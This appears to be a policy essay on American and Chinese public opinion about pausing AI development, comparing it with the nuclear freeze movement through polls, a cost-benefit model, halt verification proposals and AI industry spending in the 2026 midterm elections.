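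The apps people use suggest that the rivalry matters less to them in private life. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores after its release in January 2025. A third of American adults also say they use TikTok, despite repeated calls to shut it down on security grounds. This is weak evidence about their views on security, because a person can use a Chinese app and still want the American armed forces to have the better AI. But it does show that people can choose a useful product despite a security warning when they bear little of the risk.

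Rivalry made more difference when Gallup asked about weapons. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39% of respondents to the 2025 survey supported American development of autonomous weapons that use AI, and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked the same respondents to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, support rose 14 points to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. Some of the change may come from the wording of the second question, which prompts people to reconsider. But an enemy's weapon is a more definite threat than a rival's general lead in AI, so people would plausibly give up more caution to match it.

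### Pausing alone and pausing together

In 1982 most Americans wanted a nuclear freeze if the Soviet Union joined it, and only a minority wanted one regardless. None of the AI polls above distinguishes a pause by the United States alone from a joint pause with China, so people who support a pause may have either in mind.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported in October 2025 that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Respondents who pictured every laboratory in the world stopping would have had little reason to think about China. The same problem affects the Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 55% said slowing down AI development would be good, 13% said it would be bad, and about a third were unsure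 or didn't answer. Many respondents probably imagined an industry-wide slowdown, since 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

Some older poll answers suggest how Americans would respond to a question about an agreement with Beijing. In 2024, America's New Majority Project found that 66% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans doubted Chinese compliance, so advocates of a mutual pause could not rely on either party's voters to take China's word. Americans also seem to prefer developing AI with allies to developing it alone. Vigers and Lall report that in the Gallup survey, 42% wanted the United States to advance AI with a broad group of allies, 19% with its closest allies and 14% independently.

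In its 2024 poll, the AI Policy Institute offered voters an option between an agreement and a race. Half thought the United States should use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Only 23% thought it should build powerful AI as fast as possible to get a decisive advantage over China, according to TIME. The first option would restrain China without requiring anyone to trust it, which may explain some of its appeal. But the question assumed that the United States had an advantage and could enforce such rules on other countries, and by 2026 few Americans would have agreed that it had one.

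People in these polls may also reject a pause for different reasons. Some want AI to develop quickly whatever China does, while others would accept a verified joint pause but assumed China would carry on. The second group matters more to campaigners because inspection could win it over, but a single question about "a pause" cannot measure its size.

### Good for me, bad for society

Unlike nuclear weapons, AI offers many people private benefits. In the October 2026 poll for ABC and the Washington Post, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad, while 42% said it was good for society and 57% said it was bad. If the same people answered both questions, at least 7% must have called AI good for themselves but bad for society. The overlap is probably larger, but the share who called AI good for themselves was only 8 points higher than the share who called it good for society.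 Strong opinions were mostly negative on both questions. On the personal question, 15% called AI extremely bad and 3% called it extremely good.

The gap was a little wider a year earlier. Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?* found that half of the 1,005 registered voters surveyed in November 2025 called AI a good thing in day-to-day life, while 37% called it good for society in general. Among those with jobs, 51% said it was good for their current job and 43% said it was good for their long-term career.

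That difference may explain why, in other polls, more people expect AI to harm them than to help them. In a mid-March 2026 Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 adults, 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, as Birnbaum (2026) reports in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*. In a February survey in Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026), more people expected a negative than a positive effect over the next 20 years, even on themselves. Both questions are about the future, so someone who finds a chatbot useful today but expects to lose their job to AI could reasonably answer them negatively and still answer ABC's question positively.

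Results also depend on whether pollsters press for an answer. Ipsos carried out both the ABC poll and the Reuters poll, three weeks apart. In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. In the Reuters poll, 39% said it was having a negative effect on society, 11% said a positive one, and half were unsure or did not answer. Many of the 42% evidently only leaned towards "good" when they had to choose, and the same is probably true of many of the 57% who said "bad".

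Few people expect large benefits from AI, even when pollsters name them. In the ABC poll, 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, about the same share as saw a high risk of extinction. Only 20% saw a big chance that it would make people more productive, and only 13% saw a big chance that it would create many new jobs, while 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. CBS found that more workers expected AI to make their own jobs easier than expected it to make them harder, though workers also tended to expect fewer jobs overall.

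Medicine is the clearest exception. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans what effect AI would have in 13 areas over the next ten years. A spring survey of 1,330 adults covered seven of the areas, and a summer survey of 1,320 covered the other six. The table shows some of the answers.

| Area | Survey | Positive effect | Negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
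| Medical research and discoveries | February-March | 57% | 16% |
| Effectiveness of government services | February-March | 24% | 31% |
| Education and skills | June-July | 29% | 40% |
| The economy | February-March | 19% | 38% |
| Household utility costs | February-March | 14% | 38% |
| Employment and jobs | June-July | 12% | 58% |
| Personal privacy and data security | June-July | 6% | 69% |

AI's medical discoveries lie mostly in the future, so a pause on more advanced models could delay them. It would leave today's chatbots running, much as the Freeze would have left existing missiles in place, and people who use them would lose only the improvements. Campaigners can therefore answer someone who likes AI for writing letters more easily than someone who hopes it will cure a relative, for whom the delay is a real loss.

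The summer survey also offers a rough test of whether benefiting personally from AI turns people against restraint. Among heavy users, who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 29% expected it to have a positive effect on the country over ten years and 29% a negative one. Among people who had not used it in the past month, 9% expected a positive effect and 54% a negative one. Yet 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of non-users. Heavy users were also almost as likely as non-users to oppose new data centres in their own area (60% compared with 64%).

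People who like AI use it more, so these figures cannot show that using it changes anyone's mind. But they count against the idea that people who find a product useful come to side with the industry. Heavy users would probably keep their chatbots under regulation, and they might object more to a measure that took them away.

In a survey of Americans published by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 35.6% agreed that AI's potential benefits would make it irresponsible not to create it, and almost half disagreed that creating it would be wrong whatever the benefits. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken between 27 February and 3 March 2026, 34% said AI's benefits outweighed its costs and 57% said the opposite, according to The Washington Times (2026).

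### The economy and national security

AI might also serve as a public good by making the whole country richer or safer. Opinion about the economy is mixed at best. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that in Gallup's 2025 survey, 61% thought AI would improve American scientific research and 43% thought it would help the economy. A few months later, the Annenberg survey found that only 19% expected a positive effect on the economy. Annenberg let people say that good and bad effects would be equal, which 26% did, and another 17% were not sure, so the drop from 43% is partly due to the wording of the question.

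But opinion became more negative in 2026 on questions that stayed the same. Nearly four in ten Americans told Bentley University and Gallup that AI did more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. In that survey, nearly eight in ten expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years, and 6% expected it to increase them.

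Americans are even less sure that AI gives them a security benefit. Gallup found that 37% thought it would reduce the country's national security risks and 41% thought it would increase them. But 87% said foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, so the doubt does not come from indifference to foreign threats. More people thought AI would improve the military's ability to detect threats and analyse intelligence than thought it would reduce it. Americans seem to think AI helps both their armed forces and their enemies. Someone who believes this may oppose slowing down at home, since American restraint would not stop the attacks, or may favour limits on everyone.

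In an October 2026 ABC and Washington Post poll, 30% of respondents, including 41% of Republicans and 25% of Democrats, said AI had a big chance of leading to American dominance in AI technology. More people therefore want the country to lead than expect it to, and those who doubt it will win the race have less to lose by slowing down.

A spring survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center may not show whether Americans expect AI to help or hurt them in competition with China, because two reports on it word the item differently. The August report lists "U.S. competition with China" among 13 areas, with 5% expecting AI to have a positive effect and 43% a negative one. An earlier report (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) words the item as "Relations between the United States and China". If respondents heard the earlier wording, the 43% were predicting worse relations, which they could do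 whether they expected America to win or lose.

### Public opinion in China

Chinese people seem to think they have much more to gain from AI than Americans do. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of respondents in China said its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States, according to Lawfare. The American figure is almost the same as NBC's, which makes it more credible. A University College London survey described Chinese attitudes as "strikingly positive" and found that fewer than 10% of respondents worried that AI would reduce job openings, according to the South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs* (2026). In the Quinnipiac poll, 70% of Americans thought AI would reduce job opportunities. The difference between expecting fewer jobs and worrying about them can hardly explain so large a gap.

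The Chinese public has also shown less interest in a pause. A 2023 open letter asked laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for six months. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reports that surveys found 51% to 61% of Americans supported the idea, while the Center for Long-Term AI found 27.4% support in a Chinese sample. Its own 2024 survey of students at two leading universities asked about a pause of at least six months "worldwide", and the students leaned against it. Since the question covered every country, they were not simply refusing to let China stop alone.

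These pause surveys are old by the standards of AI, and students at top universities may hope to work in the industry. People in China may also be wary of criticising a technology that their government promotes. Still, the results agree with those of the newer surveys. They matter to American campaigners, even though Chinese leaders do not need votes, because many Americans would support a pause only if they believed China would join it. So far there is little sign that the Chinese public is pressing its government to join one.

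## Comparing deterrence with AI's benefits as obstacles to restraint

Campaigners for AI restraint face the same demand that the Freeze did, that the rival must stop too. They also have to deal with people who use the technology every day or have money in it.

### Three views of the comparison

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI is harder to restrain than nuclear weapons because its military and economic value reinforce each other. On this view, nuclear weapons had great military value but very little commercial value, so governments that eased their military rivalry had no other strong reason to keep building them. With AI, they would still have an economic reason. Companies would keep improving the same models to win customers even if governments stopped competing for military AI, and armed forces would still want better systems if companies agreed to slow down.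 Dasdan also thinks a government cannot stop only the military work, because military and commercial AI use the same models and chips.

Dasdan's working paper, written with help from AI systems, also tries to measure the difficulty. It rates a problem on five conditions: how many actors there are, how much each harms the others by going ahead, how much each gains from going ahead whatever the others do, how much they all lose if nobody stops, and how hard an agreement is to enforce. Each rating runs from 10 for low to 10,000 for extreme, and the index is the fifth root of the product of the five ratings. AI scores 3,981 and the nuclear-age rivalry scores 1,000.

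The two index values differ by a factor of four, though Dasdan calls this a difference of orders of magnitude. Moving one rating by one step changes the index by a factor of about 1.6, so the whole gap comes from a net difference of three steps, each a matter of judgement. The AI ratings also describe future systems that match or exceed human intelligence. For today's competition, Dasdan lowers two of the ratings. His formula then gives about 1,600, though he reports about 1,000. The numbers add little to the argument about military and economic value, which is plausible without them.

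Some governments have given up something valuable under public pressure, which supports a more hopeful view. Sweden worked towards a bomb in the 1950s and formally abandoned it in 1968, after opposition grew among voters and inside the governing party. In 1991 a mass protest movement helped to close the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan inherited a large Soviet arsenal that year and gave up the last warheads by 1995. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, during an energy crisis, after decades of protest. In the late 1990s European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops, despite heavy lobbying by biotechnology companies.

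Protest was only one cause in each case. Swedish leaders also doubted that a small arsenal would deter anyone and wanted the money for the welfare state, and the United States gave Kazakhstan money and technical help. Critics of the hopeful view usually reply that none of these campaigns faced an industry with as much profit at stake, or as much to spend on lobbying, as the AI companies. A more important difference here is that in several of these cases the public noticed little benefit from the technology. Swedes never had a bomb to lose, Europeans who ate imported food saw little gain from modified seeds, and German households could not tell nuclear electricity from any other kind. Fossil fuels, whose benefits people notice whenever they drive or heat a home, have proved much harder to restrain.

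Other writers doubt that nuclear history can teach much about AI, because AI has uses across the whole economy, private companies lead its development, software is hard to detect and people disagree about the danger. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. She lists these differences but finds that the comparison still gives researchers concepts for describing rivalry, helps them recognise policies that are unlikely to work and makes bold proposals easier to discuss.

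Hatz also repeats two cautions from the works she reviewed: nuclear history is a single case, and nobody can find out what would have happened if people had acted differently. Nuclear history can therefore suggest which features of a benefit make restraint difficult, but it cannot prove that the same features will decide what happens with AI. The works cover four subjects: the early control of new technologies, international strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Whether the public's belief in a benefit obstructs restraint is not among them, so this literature leaves the question largely open.

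### Who would miss the benefit

The table compares the two technologies on five features that could make a benefit harder to give up.

| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the benefit | Everyone in the country | Mainly users and owners, but everyone if AI makes the country richer or safer |
| Whether people notice it | Seldom, except in a crisis | Users do, often daily, but future cures and growth are still promises |
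| Who pays if it is lost | Everyone, if an attack or blackmail follows | Investors and employees first, then users and patients |
| Whether a mutual agreement preserves it | Mostly | The security benefit, but not the gains from new systems |
| Who profits from defending it | Governing parties, armed forces and contractors | The companies that sell AI, their investors and their political allies |

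AI's benefits are much easier to notice than deterrence's. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and these people already know what they might lose if AI were restricted. But people can also judge AI for themselves, which they could not do with deterrence, and someone disappointed by a chatbot will be less inclined to believe the company's next promise.

The losses also differ in severity and reach. Anyone who believed in deterrence thought that losing it could mean occupation or war for the whole country. Most people would lose much less from a delay to the next generation of AI, though shareholders, employees and some patients could lose a good deal. Disarmament would have taken away protection that people thought they had, while a pause on AI would mostly withhold gains that companies have promised. People generally dislike losing something more than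 missing an equal gain, so disarmament is probably harder to ask of the public than a pause.

### Adding private benefits to the model

The earlier model compared the reduced danger of nuclear war with the added danger of foreign domination. For AI, let N be the loss from a catastrophe that AI causes and C the loss from domination by a rival with better AI. Let B be the private and economic benefit that people would forgo. Restraint then looks better when

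(p − q) × N > (r − s) × C + B

The numbers are again made up. Let C be 1 and N be 20, and suppose restraint cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The gain is 0.01 × 20, or 0.20. B is on the same scale, so a citizen with a B of 0.15 would accept a 15-point rise in the chance of foreign domination rather than lose AI's benefits. For the table, suppose also that stopping alone adds 10 points to that chance and that a mutual halt adds nothing.

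| Choice | Rivalry cost | Benefits lost | Total cost | Better than carrying on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop alone, B = 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Stop alone, B = 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | No |
| Mutual halt, B = 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Mutual halt, B = 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | No |

In the nuclear model, an agreement that both sides kept could remove nearly all of the downside of restraint. With AI, an agreement with China removes the downside that comes from rivalry but leaves B, and once B is above 0.20 this citizen will reject even a perfect treaty. Campaigners who had persuaded everyone to trust the inspectors would still have to address AI's benefits, such as chatbots and cancer research.

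The table overstates the benefit of stopping alone, because if the United States stops and China does not, a catastrophe that starts in a Chinese laboratory can still kill Americans. If an American halt cuts the danger by only 0.4 points, for example, the gain falls to 0.08, which is less than the rivalry cost of 0.10 even if B is zero. British unilateralists had a better case, since they could argue that a country without nuclear weapons or American bases was a less likely target. AI campaigners therefore have more reason than CND had to ask for a mutual halt from the start.

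The model can also make the private benefit look like a bigger obstacle than it is, because B can be negative. A translator who expects AI to take her work would gain from a delay. A B of −0.10 would cancel the rivalry cost of stopping alone, so she would support a halt even if it reduced the danger only slightly. More Americans expect AI to harm them than to help them, so B may be below zero for a large part of the public, though certainly not for the companies' owners.

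Economists disagree about how much AI adds for the country as a whole. Daron Acemoglu, a sceptic, estimated that it would raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years. His estimate predates the models of 2026, so it may prove far too low. Dasdan cites Acemoglu but misreads the estimate as annual growth, and answers that even a small advantage forces companies to keep up with competitors. This explains well why companies race, and why none could halt alone without falling behind. But it does not make B any larger for a citizen, who might lose very little if they all halted.

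### What people would keep under a halt

How much of AI's benefits people lose depends on what restraint forbids. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes a halt that would ban training runs using more than a certain amount of computing power. Governments would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and check on one another. People could keep using existing systems, provided that none was catastrophically dangerous. Barnett wants to allow this partly for political reasons, because the public would give up less.

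Suppose half of B comes from systems already in use. A citizen with a B of 0.25 then loses only 0.125 in a mutual halt and supports it, although they rejected a halt that took away all of B. For a citizen with a B of 0.15, even stopping alone is slightly better than continuing, because the loss of 0.175 is smaller than the gain if stopping really cuts the danger by a full point.

Nuclear campaigners never had this advantage. The danger of nuclear war came from weapons that already existed, so the Freeze would have preserved most of the danger along with deterrence. Much of the danger people fear from AI would come from systems that nobody has built yet. A halt could in principle prevent those systems and still leave people most of the AI they use now.

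The advantage may not last. Barnett's broad definition of a catastrophically dangerous system includes any model that could substantially help develop a harmful one, and he warns that companies are racing to automate AI research. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, and use is much harder to control. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. No one yet knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. If governments did not trust the monitoring at all, their last resort would be to switch off the chips and let inspectors confirm it, and people would then lose the existing systems too.

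Better methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest of those rates, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 40 in five years. A lasting halt would therefore have to restrict some research as well as large training runs, and it might prevent useful discoveries along with dangerous ones.

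B will probably grow. Barnett lists dependence on AI among the developments that would be difficult to reverse, as businesses, armed forces and individuals come to rely on it and investors put large sums into data centres expecting progress to continue. The public's need for deterrence depended mainly on how threatening Moscow seemed, and it shrank when Gorbachev changed Soviet policy. A change in Chinese policy could not reduce people's dependence on AI in the same way. If Barnett is right, campaigners will win support for restraint more easily now than in five years, although they may also have less evidence of danger now.

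### The race argument as officials and companies make it

The American government defends AI on grounds of both wealth and security. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan, *Winning the Race*, which argued that the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages. Dasdan describes this combination as a trap, because it leaves governments with no safe point to stop.

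In 1953, Eisenhower told Americans that security would delay their tax cuts, whereas an official who promises that AI will bring both growth and safety does not have to ask for any sacrifice. But people can compare that promise with their own lives. If voters hear that AI will make America rich while their electricity bills rise, they may begin to doubt the rest of the argument.

Companies make the race argument too, usually in support of something they want. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train models on copyrighted work, and warned that China would otherwise gain an advantage. That November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said China would win the race, while his company was lobbying for permission to sell more chips there. The argument could still be correct, just as the Soviet army was real even though arms manufacturers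 profited from the Cold War. But the public heard the argument mainly from ministers and presidents during the Cold War, and voters have more reason to discount it when it comes from a company with a product to sell.

Dasdan cites the war in Ukraine as evidence that restraint fails between rivals. Both sides had few drones when Russia invaded in February 2022, and within two years they were using thousands a month, despite years of international discussion about controlling such weapons. The war shows how quickly countries adopt a useful weapon while fighting for survival, but it is weaker evidence about rivals at peace. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, limited their missiles by treaty while each could destroy the other.

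The treaties worked because each side could check on the other, and Dasdan considers such checks impossible for AI because software is easy to copy and hide. Barnett disagrees, because a small number of factories make nearly all the most advanced AI chips and most of those chips sit in relatively few large data centres, so inspectors would have something physical to count. He notes that the superpowers accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties despite their deep distrust. Hatz reports that a study of nuclear verification reached a similar conclusion, that checking an AI agreement might be manageable if governments prepared early and concentrated on chips.

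An agreement would also have to look fair to both countries. Hatz concludes from the literature that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed to make American nuclear dominance permanent. Beijing could likewise object to a halt that left American companies ahead. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. A dialogue is far from a halt, and the Cold War superpowers also talked for decades while they built more warheads. Still, voters who see their government negotiating with China have some reason to question the claim that China would never agree to anything.

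### Public money and private money

Governments paid for nuclear weapons out of taxes, so campaigners could try to block the funding, as opponents of the MX missile briefly did in 1982. Investors and customers pay for most AI development, so it continues unless campaigners win a legislative majority for a law restricting it, and the industry only has to block that law.

The industry has organised to do so. Leading the Future, a political funding network that wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was among its backers. Individual donors gave far more. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans,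 and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million. These donors also had other political interests, so not all of the money should be counted as spending on AI.

But the industry is also divided. Public First, which supports stricter rules, spent more than $63 million by its own count, with money from the AI company Anthropic, its co-founder Dario Amodei and other supporters of AI safety. A missile manufacturer would probably not have funded candidates who supported the Freeze. The split gives advocates of regulation a well-funded ally, but its support has limits. Both networks promote AI and draw largely on technology money, and a donor that wants safety standards for its industry may not want the industry halted.

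The New York contest showed how hard it is to measure what the money achieved. Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, nearly twice as much, though Miller and colleagues describe him as buried by the industry's money. Other donors opposing him may have made up the difference, or voters may have preferred his opponent for reasons unrelated to AI.

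His defeat also hurt the winners. It mobilised supporters of AI safety, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. Just before the election, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI funding groups were changing their tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Leading the Future had announced $140 million in commitments, but its known spending was well under half of that.

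### AI in the midterm elections

According to Chow (2026), *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and voters' anger about AI data centres helped some of them. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas made data centres central to their campaigns and defeated Republican incumbents. Two state legislators known for their AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won House seats with help from Public First. In South Carolina, which Donald Trump had carried by 18 points, the Republican senator Darline Graham lost despite more than $4 million from Leading the Future's side.

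The two networks' totals can mislead, because many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats and would have won anyway. It could claim 41 winners out of 48 candidates for Congress, with two races still undecided, and Public First ten out of 17. Closer races are more informative. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races with a result by 4 November, of which the side backed by crypto and AI groups lost nine. Those groups spent $74.7 million on losing campaigns in these races and $28.3 million on winning ones. Much of the money came from the cryptocurrency industry, whose main group spent $166 million over the whole election, so these results are a poor measure of what voters thought of AI.

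AI's effect is also hard to separate from everything else that helped the Democrats. In early exit polls from CBS News (2026), voters' top concerns were the economy and the state of democracy, and about six in ten said Trump was a factor in their vote. A national swing large enough to win South Carolina would have elected many candidates who never mentioned data centres. The best test would compare Democrats who campaigned on the subject with similar Democrats who did not.

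More than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor, though not the most important one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities opposed having one in their own community. Most Republicans were also opposed but still voted Republican, much as many Freeze supporters voted for Reagan in 1984.

The prospect of economic benefits did not stop forty-three cities from voting to restrict data centres. In CBS polling earlier in the year, more people thought a data centre would be good for local tax revenue than bad, but they were sceptical about having one nearby because of its effects on the environment and resources. Building one usually requires local permission, so residents could stop a project without waiting for Congress.

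But these voters gave up very little. Residents who refuse a data centre keep their chatbots, and they do not expect to fall under Chinese domination as a result. In the model, both B and r − s are close to zero for them, so even a modest local harm justifies refusal. The campaign against nuclear fallout succeeded under similar conditions, and the tests continued underground afterwards. Companies can likewise build their data centres elsewhere. The votes are good evidence that people will reject AI's local harms, but they do not show how many would accept a pause that delayed new medicines or let China catch up.

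Candidates the industry backed did not always support its position either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and supported state AI rules that the network's donors opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, called for federal guardrails. The network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, noted that an AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate. That makes a bill easier to block than to pass, so even in a Congress where many members campaigned against the industry, it may be able to delay or weaken regulation.
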